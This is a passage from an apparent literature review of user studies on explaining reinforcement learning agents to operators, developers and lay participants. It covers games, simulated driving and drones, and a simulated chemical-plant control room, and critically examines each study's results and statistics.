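The differences were significant in every scenario, which supported the study's hypothesis that explanations would help people recognise the cause of a failure. The questionnaires supported its other three hypotheses, that explanations would increase satisfaction, increase trust and reduce workload. Participants took about the same time per scenario with explanations (3.55 minutes) as without (3.68 minutes), despite the extra pictures.

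These are large effects, but the task suited the explanation unusually well. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in surroundings that never changed, so that it would fail when they moved something. The generated picture therefore closely resembled the kitchen before the change, and participants could find the answer by comparing two images. An agent trained on varied air traffic has no single normal scene for a controller to compare with the current one.

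The increase in trust is also puzzling, because the agent had trouble in all four scenarios. One item on the questionnaire read "I am wary of the tool", and some participants may have thought "the tool" meant the error report.

### Judging whether an update helped

An operator may also have to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with 280 online participants and an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. A blue ball was worth 4 points, a green one 2 and a red one −2. The agent lost 3 points for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step.

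In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent on one board and corrected the actions they disagreed with. The researchers had trained a set of policies in advance, and the software then selected the one that agreed best with the corrections so far. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. Three groups then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose one. The same-board group saw them on the board from that round, the random-board group on a board drawn at random, and the contrast group on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group only read that the agent had changed, and had to accept the new policy.

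The first hypothesis was that the contrast group would be best at recognising which policy was better. When success was measured by average scores over 18 boards, the contrast group did significantly better than each of the other groups. The comparison with the control group means little, because those participants had no choice to make. Their "correct choices" are just the 65 percent of updates that happened to help. When success was measured only on the board that participants had corrected, the same-board group did best. It was significantly better than the contrast and random-board groups, but not significantly better than the control group.

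The second hypothesis was that contrast would help most when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases the contrast group chose the better policy 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent for the same-board group, which therefore accepted most of the harmful updates. The same-board group had watched the agent on the board where they had corrected its mistakes, so an improvement there could easily have hidden a decline elsewhere. When the update improved the agent, the contrast group was only slightly better at judging it across boards.

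The results partly supported the third hypothesis, that contrast would give people a more accurate picture of what the agent could do. The contrast group's final agents scored 9.77 points on average, significantly more than those of the random-board group (9.02) and the control group (8.11). Participants then chose whether they or the agent would play a final round for a bonus. The contrast group chose the agent significantly more often than the random-board group did. It also chose the agent more often than the same-board and control groups, but those differences fell just short of significance (p = 0.068 and 0.078). The contrast group was the only one in which people who let the agent play had better agents than those who did not. This is close to appropriate reliance, though it is based on one decision per person.

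The three groups that saw explanations did not differ significantly in their overall satisfaction with them. The same-board group agreed more strongly than the others that the display had shown how their feedback changed the agent. They were right, but seeing this did not help them recognise harmful updates.

Solomon and colleagues' method would be difficult to use outside a game. To find the board with the greatest contrast, the software has to score both policies with the formula that defines what the user wants. Designers who had such a formula for air traffic could calculate which policy was better without asking a controller. Without a formula, they would need another way to find revealing situations, such as looking for those where the two policies take different actions.

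### Choosing scenes and annotating them

Solomon and colleagues changed only the scene that people saw, without drawing anything on top of it. Earlier researchers trusted annotation more. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants watched clips of Pac-Man and judged whether a saliency map belonged to the clip they had just seen. They could match maps to scenes, but a person can do that without learning why the agent moved as it did.

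A year later, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with reward decomposition, drawn as bars. The laboratory study had 124 participants, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. The agent played a simple war game in which it had to attack something in one of four quadrants. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target and then saw what the agent did, with saliency maps, reward bars, both or no explanation.

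Afterwards, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions. Only the group with both displays scored significantly higher than the group with neither. Taken together, participants who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored significantly higher than those who had not. The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

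The reward bars also exposed a fault in the agent's Q-values, which included heavy penalties for damaging friendly units even for many attacks on enemies. The agent had sometimes attacked at random during training, and its estimates still allowed for such accidents although the finished agent no longer made random moves. Only eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars. A developer would want to know about the fault, and an operator relying on the displayed values might too.

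No group got better at predicting the agent's choices over the 14 decisions, and accuracy depended heavily on the situation. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, every group did worse than guessing. At three other decisions, the participants with both displays did worst and those with neither did best. Participants with neither display could use a simple rule that happened to be right, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy, while some of those with both tried to take account of everything they had seen. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) later reanalysed these predictions alongside data from a task with 144 possible actions, where naming the exact action is much harder than choosing one of four.

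In 2021, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested the choice of scenes and the use of saliency maps separately in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*. They showed 133 online participants short clips of three Pac-Man agents. Some participants saw clips chosen at random from the agents' play. The others saw a summary of behaviour that software made from varied moments when the available actions had very different Q-values. Half of each group also saw saliency maps laid over the clips.

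The selected clips made people significantly better at naming the objects that mattered to each agent, and more satisfied. The maps did not significantly affect either. They seemed to help people write better descriptions of the agents' strategies, but only with the selected clips, and the effect was not significant. Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers, and one wrote: "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant". Another did not know whether it was better for an AI to look around the board or to concentrate on a small area. The researchers point out that a saliency map for a photograph only has to pick out the object that the software recognised, while viewers of a game also have to infer how a highlighted object affects what the agent does in the long run.

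Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) replaced the saliency maps with reward bars in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They asked people to work out the priorities of agents playing Pac-Man and driving on a simulated motorway. One driving agent, for example, earned most for speeding up, and another for keeping to the right-hand lane. The bars helped more than selected scenes did. The scenes still helped in Pac-Man, and combining them with the bars was useful when an agent's priorities were nearly equal. According to the GANterfactual-RL paper by Huber and colleagues, participants with reward bars scored 60 percent of the maximum, compared with 37 percent for those with saliency maps in the 2021 study, on similar but not identical tasks.

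In this kind of test, however, participants can often get much of the answer just by looking for the tallest labelled reward bar. The bars' success is therefore weak evidence that they would help someone judge a particular action.

### Reasons in words

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, generated answers to "why" and "why not" questions about an agent that played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. They hand-drew a graph of which quantities in the game affect which others, and the software learned the strength of these links while the agent trained. When a user asks why the agent built supply depots rather than barracks, the software follows the consequences of both actions through the graph and reports where they differ. The answer is that the agent needs more supply depots to destroy more enemy units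 and buildings.

The researchers divided 120 online participants equally between four conditions. After watching clips of the agent, with or without explanations, participants predicted its next action in eight new clips. They scored two points for a right answer and one for "I don't know", so always answering "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16. Participants without explanations averaged 8.5, those told only which variables were relevant averaged 9.0, and those given causal explanations averaged 10.9. Scores with causal explanations were significantly higher than in either of the other two conditions. Participants given a more detailed version of the causal explanations averaged 10.2, which was not significantly better than no explanation.

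Causal explanations did not raise trust significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that the agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent was untrustworthy, it is a good sign that the explanations did not raise trust.

Madumal and colleagues followed this up in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adding a decision tree that represents the agent's policy. Saulières criticises the reliance on a hand-made graph. Experts could draw one for air traffic, but it would show how they think actions affect the traffic, and a trained agent might be responding to something else. The learned links predicted the agent's actions with up to 95 percent accuracy in StarCraft, but with only 57 percent accuracy for a simulated walking robot.

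In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) replaced the hand-made graph with extra networks, one for each source of reward, which learned how strongly that source affects each state. The software used these networks to compare the agent's route with the one the user had expected, and turned the result into a sentence. In a grid world, it might state that going down leads past the dangerous blue obstacles and that going up "feels safer".

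In the experiment, 81 online participants predicted whether the agent would go up or down. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone was wrong and had something to learn. Of the participants who read the sentences, 86 percent got both of the next two rounds right, compared with 67 percent of those who saw average Q-values for the two routes, 63 percent of those who saw a heat map of values across the grid, and 55 percent of those who got no explanation. Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with about 20 people per group.

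Unsurprisingly, people found the sentences easier to understand than the Q-values or the heat map. The sentence gave the colour of the dangerous obstacles, the one fact participants needed, whereas the Q-values of two routes might be 9.85 and 9.69. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also applied their method to a more complicated game with many sources of reward, but tested it there by computer, without participants. It is still unclear whether people could understand such sentences when a decision involves a dozen considerations.

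### Counterfactual images and the choice of an agent

In their GANterfactual-RL study, Huber and colleagues tested whether people understood three Pac-Man agents and could choose the better one for surviving or for collecting points. The explanations were altered images of the game. For example, if an agent avoids the shortest path to a pill, the software might remove a ghost and show that the agent would then take that path, which suggests that the agent took the detour because of the ghost. Participants moved a slider to fade from the original image to the altered one.

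The analysis covered 81 people, of whom 30 saw no altered images, 28 saw images from an older method and 23 saw images from the new one. They tried to identify the most important object for each of three agents. The average scores out of 3 were 0.8 without images, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the new one. The new method's score was significantly better than both others. The comparison slightly favours the new method because the researchers excluded seven of its 30 participants and nobody from the group without images. One ground for exclusion was never looking at the altered images, which could not apply to people who had none.

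Many of the altered images misrepresented the agent. When Huber and colleagues fed them back to the Pac-Man agents, images from the new method produced the intended action only 46 to 59 percent of the time, and those from the older method 20 to 28 percent. People still learned something from the images, perhaps just by noticing that ghosts kept changing for one agent and pills for another. A low-fidelity explanation can evidently improve understanding of an agent's general strategy, but an operator using the new method to decide about a single action would have about an even chance of seeing a false account of it.

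The better understanding did not help people choose an agent, and none of the groups differed significantly on that task. Huber and colleagues think that participants knew too little about the game. Blue ghosts are worth so many points that an aggressive agent can outscore one that survives longer. Seeing this takes knowledge of the game as well as of the agents, and people often assume that the agent that survives longer will also collect more points.

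The images also did not make participants more satisfied. Participants without them gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.77 out of 5, significantly higher than the 3.20 from participants with the older method. Several people complained about visual artefacts. The new method taught participants the most but did not raise satisfaction, so a designer who chose by satisfaction alone would have dropped it.

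### What games leave out

Games are good for comparing how much people learn from different displays. Everyone sees the same agents, and the researchers know the right answers, so they can attribute a difference between randomly assigned groups to the display. The results raise doubts about whether people can learn what an agent is trying to do from a saliency map alone. They also favour showing people well-chosen examples of behaviour. The size of any advantage is less informative because it depends heavily on how closely the explanation matches the question asked.

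The games did not impose realistic time limits. Anderson and colleagues paused the game for each decision and allowed 12 minutes for the first and 8 minutes for each of the others. The group with both saliency maps and reward bars still ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined. An air traffic controller may have less time than these participants did before two aircraft come into conflict, and has other traffic to watch. A display that works for a patient online participant could be useless to a controller who would understand it but has no time to study it.

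Operators' expertise could make explanations either less or more useful to them than to the participants in these studies. Players who have just learned the rules may benefit from an explanation because it teaches them about the game as well as the agent. Operators already know their domain, so they might gain less. But they might also succeed where Huber and colleagues' participants failed, because they know which strategy suits which purpose. Experience with games is no substitute for this knowledge. In Madumal and colleagues' study, participants' experience with StarCraft II did not correlate with how well they predicted the agent, possibly because the researchers had simplified the game.

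The experiments also involved no real danger. Participants in Solomon and colleagues' study could earn a bonus of up to £1, and those in the GANterfactual-RL study earned 5 or 10 cents per point. Such sums encourage people to pay attention, but the results cannot show how someone would weigh an agent's advice if a wrong decision could kill a patient or cause a collision. Participants mostly predicted, described or chose agents, and hardly ever had to accept or reject an action that an agent recommended.

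## Driving and hazardous navigation tasks with lay participants and developers

Driving is a convenient hazardous task for research because almost everyone has ideas about how a car should behave. A motorist expects a car to slow down behind a lorry and may have to learn that this one changes lanes instead, whereas a participant who has just learned the rules of a grid world expects little of the agent. Operators also bring expectations to their work, so driving studies include a factor that most games leave out. However, the vehicles are mostly simulated, and the participants are lay people, students or developers.

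### Predicting what a car will do

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, compared four ways of presenting the same policy. Their 231 online participants watched a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane motorway, and each saw its policy in one format:

- a decision tree
- a paragraph of text that software produced from the tree with a template
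- a simplified version of that text, with plainer wording and indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

All four had perfect fidelity because the tree was the policy itself. Tambwekar and Gombolay took that policy from a collection of 200 driving policies that people had specified by hand, not from RL. It had only three levels of questions, the most of any policy in the collection. A deep RL agent would need a surrogate tree, like those that researchers have shown to air traffic flow managers, and that tree might have to be much larger or less accurate.

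Participants first watched the car for a minute. They then saw four eight-second clips, chose what the car would do next from five options, and rated their confidence, which the researchers converted to a number from 0.2 to 1. Finally they answered the same four questions again with the explanation. One of the scores combined accuracy and confidence:

score = sum of (confidence × correctness) with the explanation − the same sum without it

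Correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A participant who answers all four questions correctly both times, but whose confidence rises from 0.6 to 1, scores 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 without having become any better at predicting the car. The researchers also counted right answers, which helps separate accuracy from confidence.

By that count, people with the tree got an estimated 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the template text. Both differences were significant. But participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree or the program. The usefulness questions included whether the agent "will improve my performance", which participants misjudged.

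The gap between preference and performance is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. The tree and both texts scored significantly higher than the program on ease of use, and the paper reports no significant difference between the tree and the texts. None of the formats significantly affected trust.

Results also depended on computer science experience, which only 46 of the 231 participants had. People with little experience did relatively better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program, while those with more experience had a weaker preference for text over the program. One participant complained that the program made them "second guess" their first answer. Few air traffic controllers or intensive care doctors are programmers, so the format with the best average results may not suit them best.

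The researchers also varied the opening video. Some participants saw the car reach a finish line and others saw it crash, although the same policy drove both times. Those who saw the crash had a significantly worse attitude to the agent, meaning that they thought using it would be less pleasant or less wise. But they predicted the car's actions about as well as the others, and their ratings of usefulness and ease of use did not differ significantly. Trust also seemed to depend on the video, but the data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical test. A crash is evidence about a policy, so a lower opinion of the car may have been justified, but the effect of the one-minute video persisted even after everyone had seen the complete policy.

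Every participant had an explanation for the second round of questions, so some of any improvement may come from seeing the same clips twice. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) solves this problem by giving its control group a placebo, a sentence stating that the car had learned to drive from human experts. The statement was true, so this car was not an RL agent either.

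Letting people choose an explanation format could do harm if they prefer one that helps them less. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants guided a self-driving car through a simulated city and decided at each junction whether to follow the agent's directions. The agent gave explanations as text, decision trees or feature importance maps. Tambwekar and Gombolay, summarizing the experiment, report that inappropriate compliance was significantly less common when the software balanced participants' preferences against their performance than when it considered only their preferences. The experiment therefore measured reliance, which driving studies rarely do.

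### Working out how to prevent a crash

In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) explained crashes by showing what the car could have done differently. They trained a deep Q-network to drive on a motorway, where it crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs. For each crash, their software looks for a changed sequence of earlier actions that would have prevented it. An ordinary counterfactual explanation might instead show that the car would have been safe in the left lane, which is useless if another car was blocking the way there. The software generates many candidate sequences and favours those that change few actions, change recent ones, and still work if the other cars behave differently. It found at least one such sequence for 89 percent of the crashes.

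Sixty lay participants then studied ten crashes. One group saw the better actions, while the other was told only which past action to change. Afterwards, both groups saw nine new crashes without explanations and had to find and correct the action at fault.

| | Saw the better actions | Saw only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action at fault | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Corrected it | 17.0% | 18.5% |

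Seeing the better actions made no significant difference to performance, but people who saw them were significantly more confident that they understood the agent. They also rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable. This added confidence is a risk, because an overconfident supervisor may not check what the agent does.

The test was demanding because participants had to draw a general lesson from ten examples, and each new crash had only one right correction. The experiment did not test whether the explanations help a developer who is investigating a particular crash and has its explanation, including a working correction, on the screen. It also cannot show whether either explanation was better than none.

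Participants' ratings can fail to reflect a real benefit, as well as suggest one that doesn't exist. In Septon and colleagues' motorway task, the reward bars helped people, but those who saw them were no more confident or satisfied than those who didn't.

### An agent under attack

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, studied an agent that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls while an attacker sometimes replaces its actions with harmful ones. Their local explanation shows an action's ordinary Q-value for the task and a Q-value for risk, which adds up the expected costs of safety violations instead of rewards. The risk value can also trigger a safety patch, in which a separate safety policy picks a different action if the agent's choice exceeds a risk threshold.

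The global explanation is a graph in which each node stands for a group of similar states and each arrow stands for an action, labelled with the probability that it leads to the next node. The combined version, xSRL, adds the two Q-values to the graph and marks which actions serve the task and which serve safety.

In three user studies, one for each kind of explanation, 270 students and online participants watched videos of the agent succeeding undisturbed, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with a patch. Each study covered three ways of making the agent safe, which gave nine groups of 30. For an attacked agent with and without a patch, participants said what it would probably do in a high-risk state, why it chose its action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also chose the safer of the two agents.

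The paper presents these results as evidence of trust, but the first three questions measure comprehension, not whether participants trusted the agent or would rely on it.

| Explanation | Right answers, no patch | Right answers, patched | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Global | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Combined | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

The last column averages the three safety methods. Shefin and colleagues had predicted that the combined explanation would beat the other two, and regard this as confirmed. But it only tied with the graph for unpatched agents, was less than 4 points ahead for patched ones, and came slightly behind when people had to choose the safer agent. The paper gives no significance tests for these differences. The graph seems to have helped, but there is little reason to think that the extra numbers did.

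The results for the individual safety methods are harder to use because one of them must be wrong. The paper gives 40.2 percent for the graph with one method, but that figure would have to be about 68 percent to produce the average of 73.7 percent. This undermines a second claim, that agents with a separate safety policy are easier to understand than an agent trained for both aims at once.

Understanding the explanation did not always help people judge safety. Participants given the local explanation of the agent that withstood attacks best answered 74 percent of the comprehension questions correctly. Only 12 of 30 recognised that this agent was safer than the unpatched one, although they had watched a video of the unpatched agent failing. Participants given graphs may have had an easier task, because the graph runs from the start to the final outcome and so shows whether the agent succeeds.

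The graphs also had low fidelity. They predicted 63 percent of the agent's actions without an attack, 43 percent under attack, and only 32 to 34 percent for the patched agents. Participants nevertheless answered most accurately about the patched agents. They evidently learned the general pattern that the agent runs into danger and gets out of it, which they could also have learned from the videos. No group saw only the videos, so the studies cannot separate the effect of the graphs from that of the videos.

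### Developers looking for faults

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten people who work with RL for *Decisions that Explain Themselves* and found that developers use explanations differently. One had a self-driving agent that kept colliding in roundabouts. The explanations suggested that the agent was treating roundabouts as junctions whose traffic lights it could not find, so the developer added a separate module for them. Another distrusted an explanation that the car had sped up because a light was about to turn green. The developer thought the agent was incapable of such reasoning and suspected that the car had sped up because the road went downhill.

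Wu and colleagues then built LangXRL, which hides one object at a time from the agent and measures how much the probabilities of the agent's actions change. It traces these influences over several time steps and puts the strongest into a template, producing sentences such as "I observed a pedestrian moving right, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian." Users can also edit what the agent observed and see whether it acts differently. The researchers compared LangXRL with an older method trained to imitate explanations written by people, and showed that method's explanations as plain text.

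The 14 participants were seven developers and seven users of their models. In a driving simulation, the researchers overrode the agent's decisions at ten moments, and the developers looked for abnormal behaviour. With LangXRL they found 61 of the 70 planted faults (ten for each developer), or 87.1 percent, compared with 66.2 percent for the older method. The paper's headline result, "20.9% more", is this difference in percentage points. The developers also reported 33 decisions that nobody had planted. Independent practitioners agreed that 27 of these were abnormal, which is perhaps the most interesting result.

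Participants later drove one car among others controlled by RL agents. They reached their destination without a collision in 90.3 percent of runs after using LangXRL and in 68.4 percent after using the older method. The abstract reports an improvement of 25.1 percent for end users. It is unclear where this figure comes from, since the two success rates differ by 21.9 percentage points, or 32 percent in relative terms. According to the description of the procedure, developers also took this test.

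A sample of seven developers can show that developers are able to use a tool, but not how much it helps them. The results for the 70 planted faults come from only these seven people, so one very observant developer can raise the total considerably. In a simple test that counts how many people improved, all seven would have to do better with LangXRL for the result to be significant (p = 0.016). With six out of seven, p would be 0.125. Wu and colleagues report only totals, without significance tests. Everyone used both systems, and they do not report whether the order varied, so practice may account for some of the difference. LangXRL also had an interactive interface and the older method did not. The percentages suggest that the idea deserves a larger trial.

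Individual comments are still informative. The explanation reduced one participant's trust for a good reason. The participant learned that the agent always ignored bicycles coming from the right, and resolved to be very careful with it.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) also lets people investigate for themselves. Users fill in menus to describe a situation, such as a car that starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4, and the software finds matching clips in recordings of the agent. To test the software, the researchers combined two trained policies into one faulty agent. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen, and then tried to collide with other cars.

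Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning took the role of developers. Eight could search for clips, while five watched a ready-made summary of important moments. Four of the eight ended with the exact trigger, compared with one of the five. Four of the five in the summary group had the right trigger among their first guesses, but three abandoned it for a vaguer answer. They could not call up the clips they needed to test their guesses, and one said that watching 100 videos "wouldn't help me because I need to refute". On a scale from 0 to 3, the summary group's average score fell from 2.0 to 1.4, while the search group's rose from 1.0 to 1.9.

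These groups are even smaller than Wu and colleagues', and the paper's first author conducted every interview. But the comparison suggests why searching might help, which a score alone could not. In a separate study, 40 lay participants learned to match searches with clips and descriptions, and about 90 percent were right on four of the six questions. That study did not ask them to find faults.

Researchers can check some explanations for developers without participants. *D'BEAST* (2026) links a driving agent's decisions to bad experiences in its training. For all 47 decisions examined, removing some of these experiences changed the agent's choice, and in 25 cases removing a single experience was enough. This is strong evidence that the explanations are faithful to how the agent makes decisions, but it does not show whether developers would find faults faster with a list of such experiences.

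### People who must act in time

One student in Amitai and colleagues' experiment spent eight minutes confirming a single guess about the faulty car, but a person supervising a moving car has only seconds. Few experiments show people an explanation and then ask whether they would take over. In an early one that used games, *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), 72 online participants saw what a policy does in its critical states, where the choice of action matters most, and then decided in which states they would take control. The researchers omitted some critical states or changed the action in them, expecting people to take over where the policy now appeared likely to fail. This comes close to testing appropriate reliance, and researchers could repeat it with moving traffic and a time limit.

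In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), people supervised a driving agent as it moved, with a forecast of its path on the screen. They were to intervene only if the path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted, and their interventions were meant to train the agent. The participants were five students who had played video games and had practised until they completed ten successful runs in a row. People can evidently use a forecast while supervising, at least after that much practice, but five participants are too few to show how much it improves their decisions.

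People who take over can make things worse, so counting interventions is not enough to evaluate an explanation. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote-controlled robots supervised simulated robots that were still learning. The participants received no explanations and tended to step in when progress stalled. Depending on the task, their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections. Drivers also take over when nothing is wrong. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites earlier research in which drivers who did this more often were less satisfied. If an explanation reduces takeovers, drivers may have become better at recognising safe behaviour, or they may just like the car more.

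Interrupting the driver also has drawbacks. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) tested warnings for people deciding whether to take over from an automated car. One participant said continuous beeping made them "indifferent to the intervention". A written reason would take longer to absorb than a beep.

Experiments with drones have mostly avoided time pressure. *Explaining autonomous drones* describes a project in which users choose which of two AI-controlled drones is better for delivering supplies in the mountains. Explanations after each decision had only a small effect on people's ability to pick the better drone. Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems*, propose combining RL with readable rules to help plan missions for drone swarms, which also happens before take-off. *Conversational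 versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) measures appropriate reliance, using the two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues, but its AI detects cyberattacks on drones and does not fly them. *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (2026) examines how disturbances affect people's decisions to intervene, and its setting could be used to test explanations during flight.

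So far, developers looking for faults have more to gain from explanations than supervisors who must act in time, although the evidence for developers comes from very small samples. Developers can test an explanation by replaying a failure or changing the situation, and discard it if it turns out to be false. A supervisor who receives a false explanation two seconds before a collision has no time to check it.

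## A simulated chemical plant run by engineering students

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had students run a simulated chemical plant while equipment failed and alarms went off. Operators of a failing plant have more time to respond than people in a moving car, but still only minutes. About half of the students had a panel with advice that came partly from deep RL. These students had to decide whether to act on the advice, which is closer to an operator's job than predicting what a car will do next.

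The plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. It has 80 alarms, some of which are irrelevant. In the simplest failure, the methanol tank's automatic control stops supplying nitrogen while a pump keeps emptying the tank. The pressure falls, and the tank may implode unless the operator sets the nitrogen flow by hand.

### From the fault to an exact setting

Most of the advice comes from a dynamic influence diagram, a network of variables linked by probabilities, with extra nodes for the operator's choices and the cost of each outcome. Copies of the network represent successive minutes. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues built it from expert knowledge, mainly the physical equations of the tank (*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, 2024).

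The diagram first looks for readings that do not fit together. For readings e₁ to eₙ it calculates:

conflict = log[P(e₁) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, …, eₙ)]

A positive result means the readings occur together less often than if they were unrelated. Suppose automatic control is on 95 percent of the time and the nitrogen flow is very low 4 percent of the time, but the two coincide only 0.1 percent of the time. With these invented numbers, the conflict is log(0.95 × 0.04 / 0.001) = 3.6. The software then tries possible faults. If a control failure has a probability of 0.1 percent and is present in nine out of ten of these coincidences, adding it to the calculation gives log(0.95 × 0.04 × 0.001 / 0.0009) = −3.2. The negative result means the fault resolves the conflict, so the diagram shows it.

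Next, the diagram compares the possible actions by their expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome h by its probability given the readings e:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

An exploding tank, for example, costs about 1 million dollars. The diagram covers the next ten minutes in one-minute steps. It recommends responding to the nitrogen failure by switching off automatic control and setting the flow to between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour. It can only give a range because it sorts every quantity into intervals to keep the calculation manageable.

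An RL agent trained for that kind of fault then picks the exact value. A deep Q-network, with its one Q-value per action, would not suit a flow that can take any value. The team used TD3, a method in which one network, the actor, outputs the setting and two others, the critics, estimate its Q-value. Such estimates tend to be too high, so both critics learn from the lower one:

target = r + γ × min[Q₁(s′, π(s′)), Q₂(s′, π(s′))]

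Here r is the latest reward, s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the setting the actor would choose in that state. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, which makes training more stable. The agent loses reward in proportion to how far the plant's readings are from their target values.

In the nitrogen example, the agent proposes 5.6, which is within the diagram's interval, so the panel displays that number. If the agent had proposed 8, the panel would have displayed only the interval.

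### What the panel explains

The panel explained the diagram's diagnosis by naming the fault and its possible consequences and giving a shortened procedure. Students could learn from it that automatic control had failed and that they needed to set the flow themselves, but not why they should choose 5.6 rather than 5 or 6. The panel did not show which readings had influenced the agent or what its Q-values were.

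The interval gives the number some context, but it comes from the diagram, not the agent. The diagram accounts for the cost of accidents, while the agent is designed to keep readings close to their targets. Even a perfect account of the diagram's reasoning would therefore describe the agent's reasoning poorly. Withholding a value is a safeguard but explains nothing, and it hides the disagreement between the two models, which an operator might want to know about.

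### The experiment

Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and both groups rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5 on average. After about an hour of training, they worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. In the first, the tank's pressure control failed. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed, and participants had to switch to a slow backup system and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. In the third, a temperature control failed and many alarms went off. Participants had to call a supervisor, then keep the reactor from overheating while someone repaired the fault on site.

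Both groups had prioritised alarms and full written procedures on the screen, but only one had the AI panel. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the public dataset from the larger experiment, in which 92 people took part in four groups. The other two groups used procedures on paper.

Abbas and colleagues report 47 participants in their comparison, but their groups of 23 without the panel and 25 with it add up to 48, the total that Mietkiewicz and colleagues report. Many of the results are based on fewer people. The performance analysis covers 21 in each group, and the first 20 participants in the dataset have no eye-tracking data.

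The researchers recorded every action in the simulator, tracked participants' eye movements, and measured pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance with a smartwatch. They measured workload with NASA-TLX and situation awareness with SART and SPAM. At the end, the group with the panel rated how explainable, trustworthy and helpful the AI's suggestions had been.

### Faster reactions, similar outcomes

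Mietkiewicz and colleagues report average reaction and response times. Reaction time ends when the participant takes manual control, and response time ends when the participant makes the correct adjustment. Asterisks mark significant differences.

| Failure | Reaction, no panel | Reaction, panel | Response, no panel | Response, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 s | 107 s* | 339 s | 259 s |
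| Nitrogen supply | 267 s | 63 s* | 361 s | 155 s* |
| Temperature control | 190 s | 117 s | 788 s | 680 s |

The panel clearly helped people start sooner in the first two scenarios. But it could indicate a fault before the alarm sounded, so part of the gain may come from the earlier warning.

Participants with the panel were also more accurate, meaning that their settings were closer to those in the procedure manual. Abbas and colleagues report better overall performance too, but they graded performance by recovery time, so this result adds little. In Mietkiewicz and colleagues' version, the fastest quarter counted as "optimal", the next quarter as "good" and everyone else as "poor". The two groups' grades did not differ in the third scenario (p = 1.00).

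The final consequences, such as a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. The panel helped least in the reactor scenario, where people needed help most. The agent recommended cooling temperatures that swung up and down, so anyone following it had to keep readjusting the control while dealing with other alarms. Abbas and colleagues suggest that in such situations it may be better to automate the control fully or to let the operator manage without exact recommendations.

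The evidence that the panel lowers workload is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Abbas and colleagues report lower NASA-TLX scores with the panel, but in Mietkiewicz and colleagues' tests the overall score did not differ significantly (p = 0.59), and only frustration, one of its six components, was significantly lower.

A follow-up with 41 of the participants supports the claim better. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) found that people with the panel had smaller pupils during critical alarms (p = 0.003), which can indicate less mental effort. Pulse, temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Pupils also shrink in brighter light, so the difference could have arisen because the two groups were looking at different things. The p-value is probably too low, because the analysis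 treated about 90 recordings as independent although most people contributed several.

### Did situation awareness fall?

Abbas and colleagues say in their abstract and conclusion that situation awareness was higher with the panel, whereas their results and discussion say it was lower. The results are more reliable, but both measures have problems.

SART combines ten ratings into three sums: the demands of the situation, the attention a person can supply, and the person's understanding. The standard formula is:

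situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

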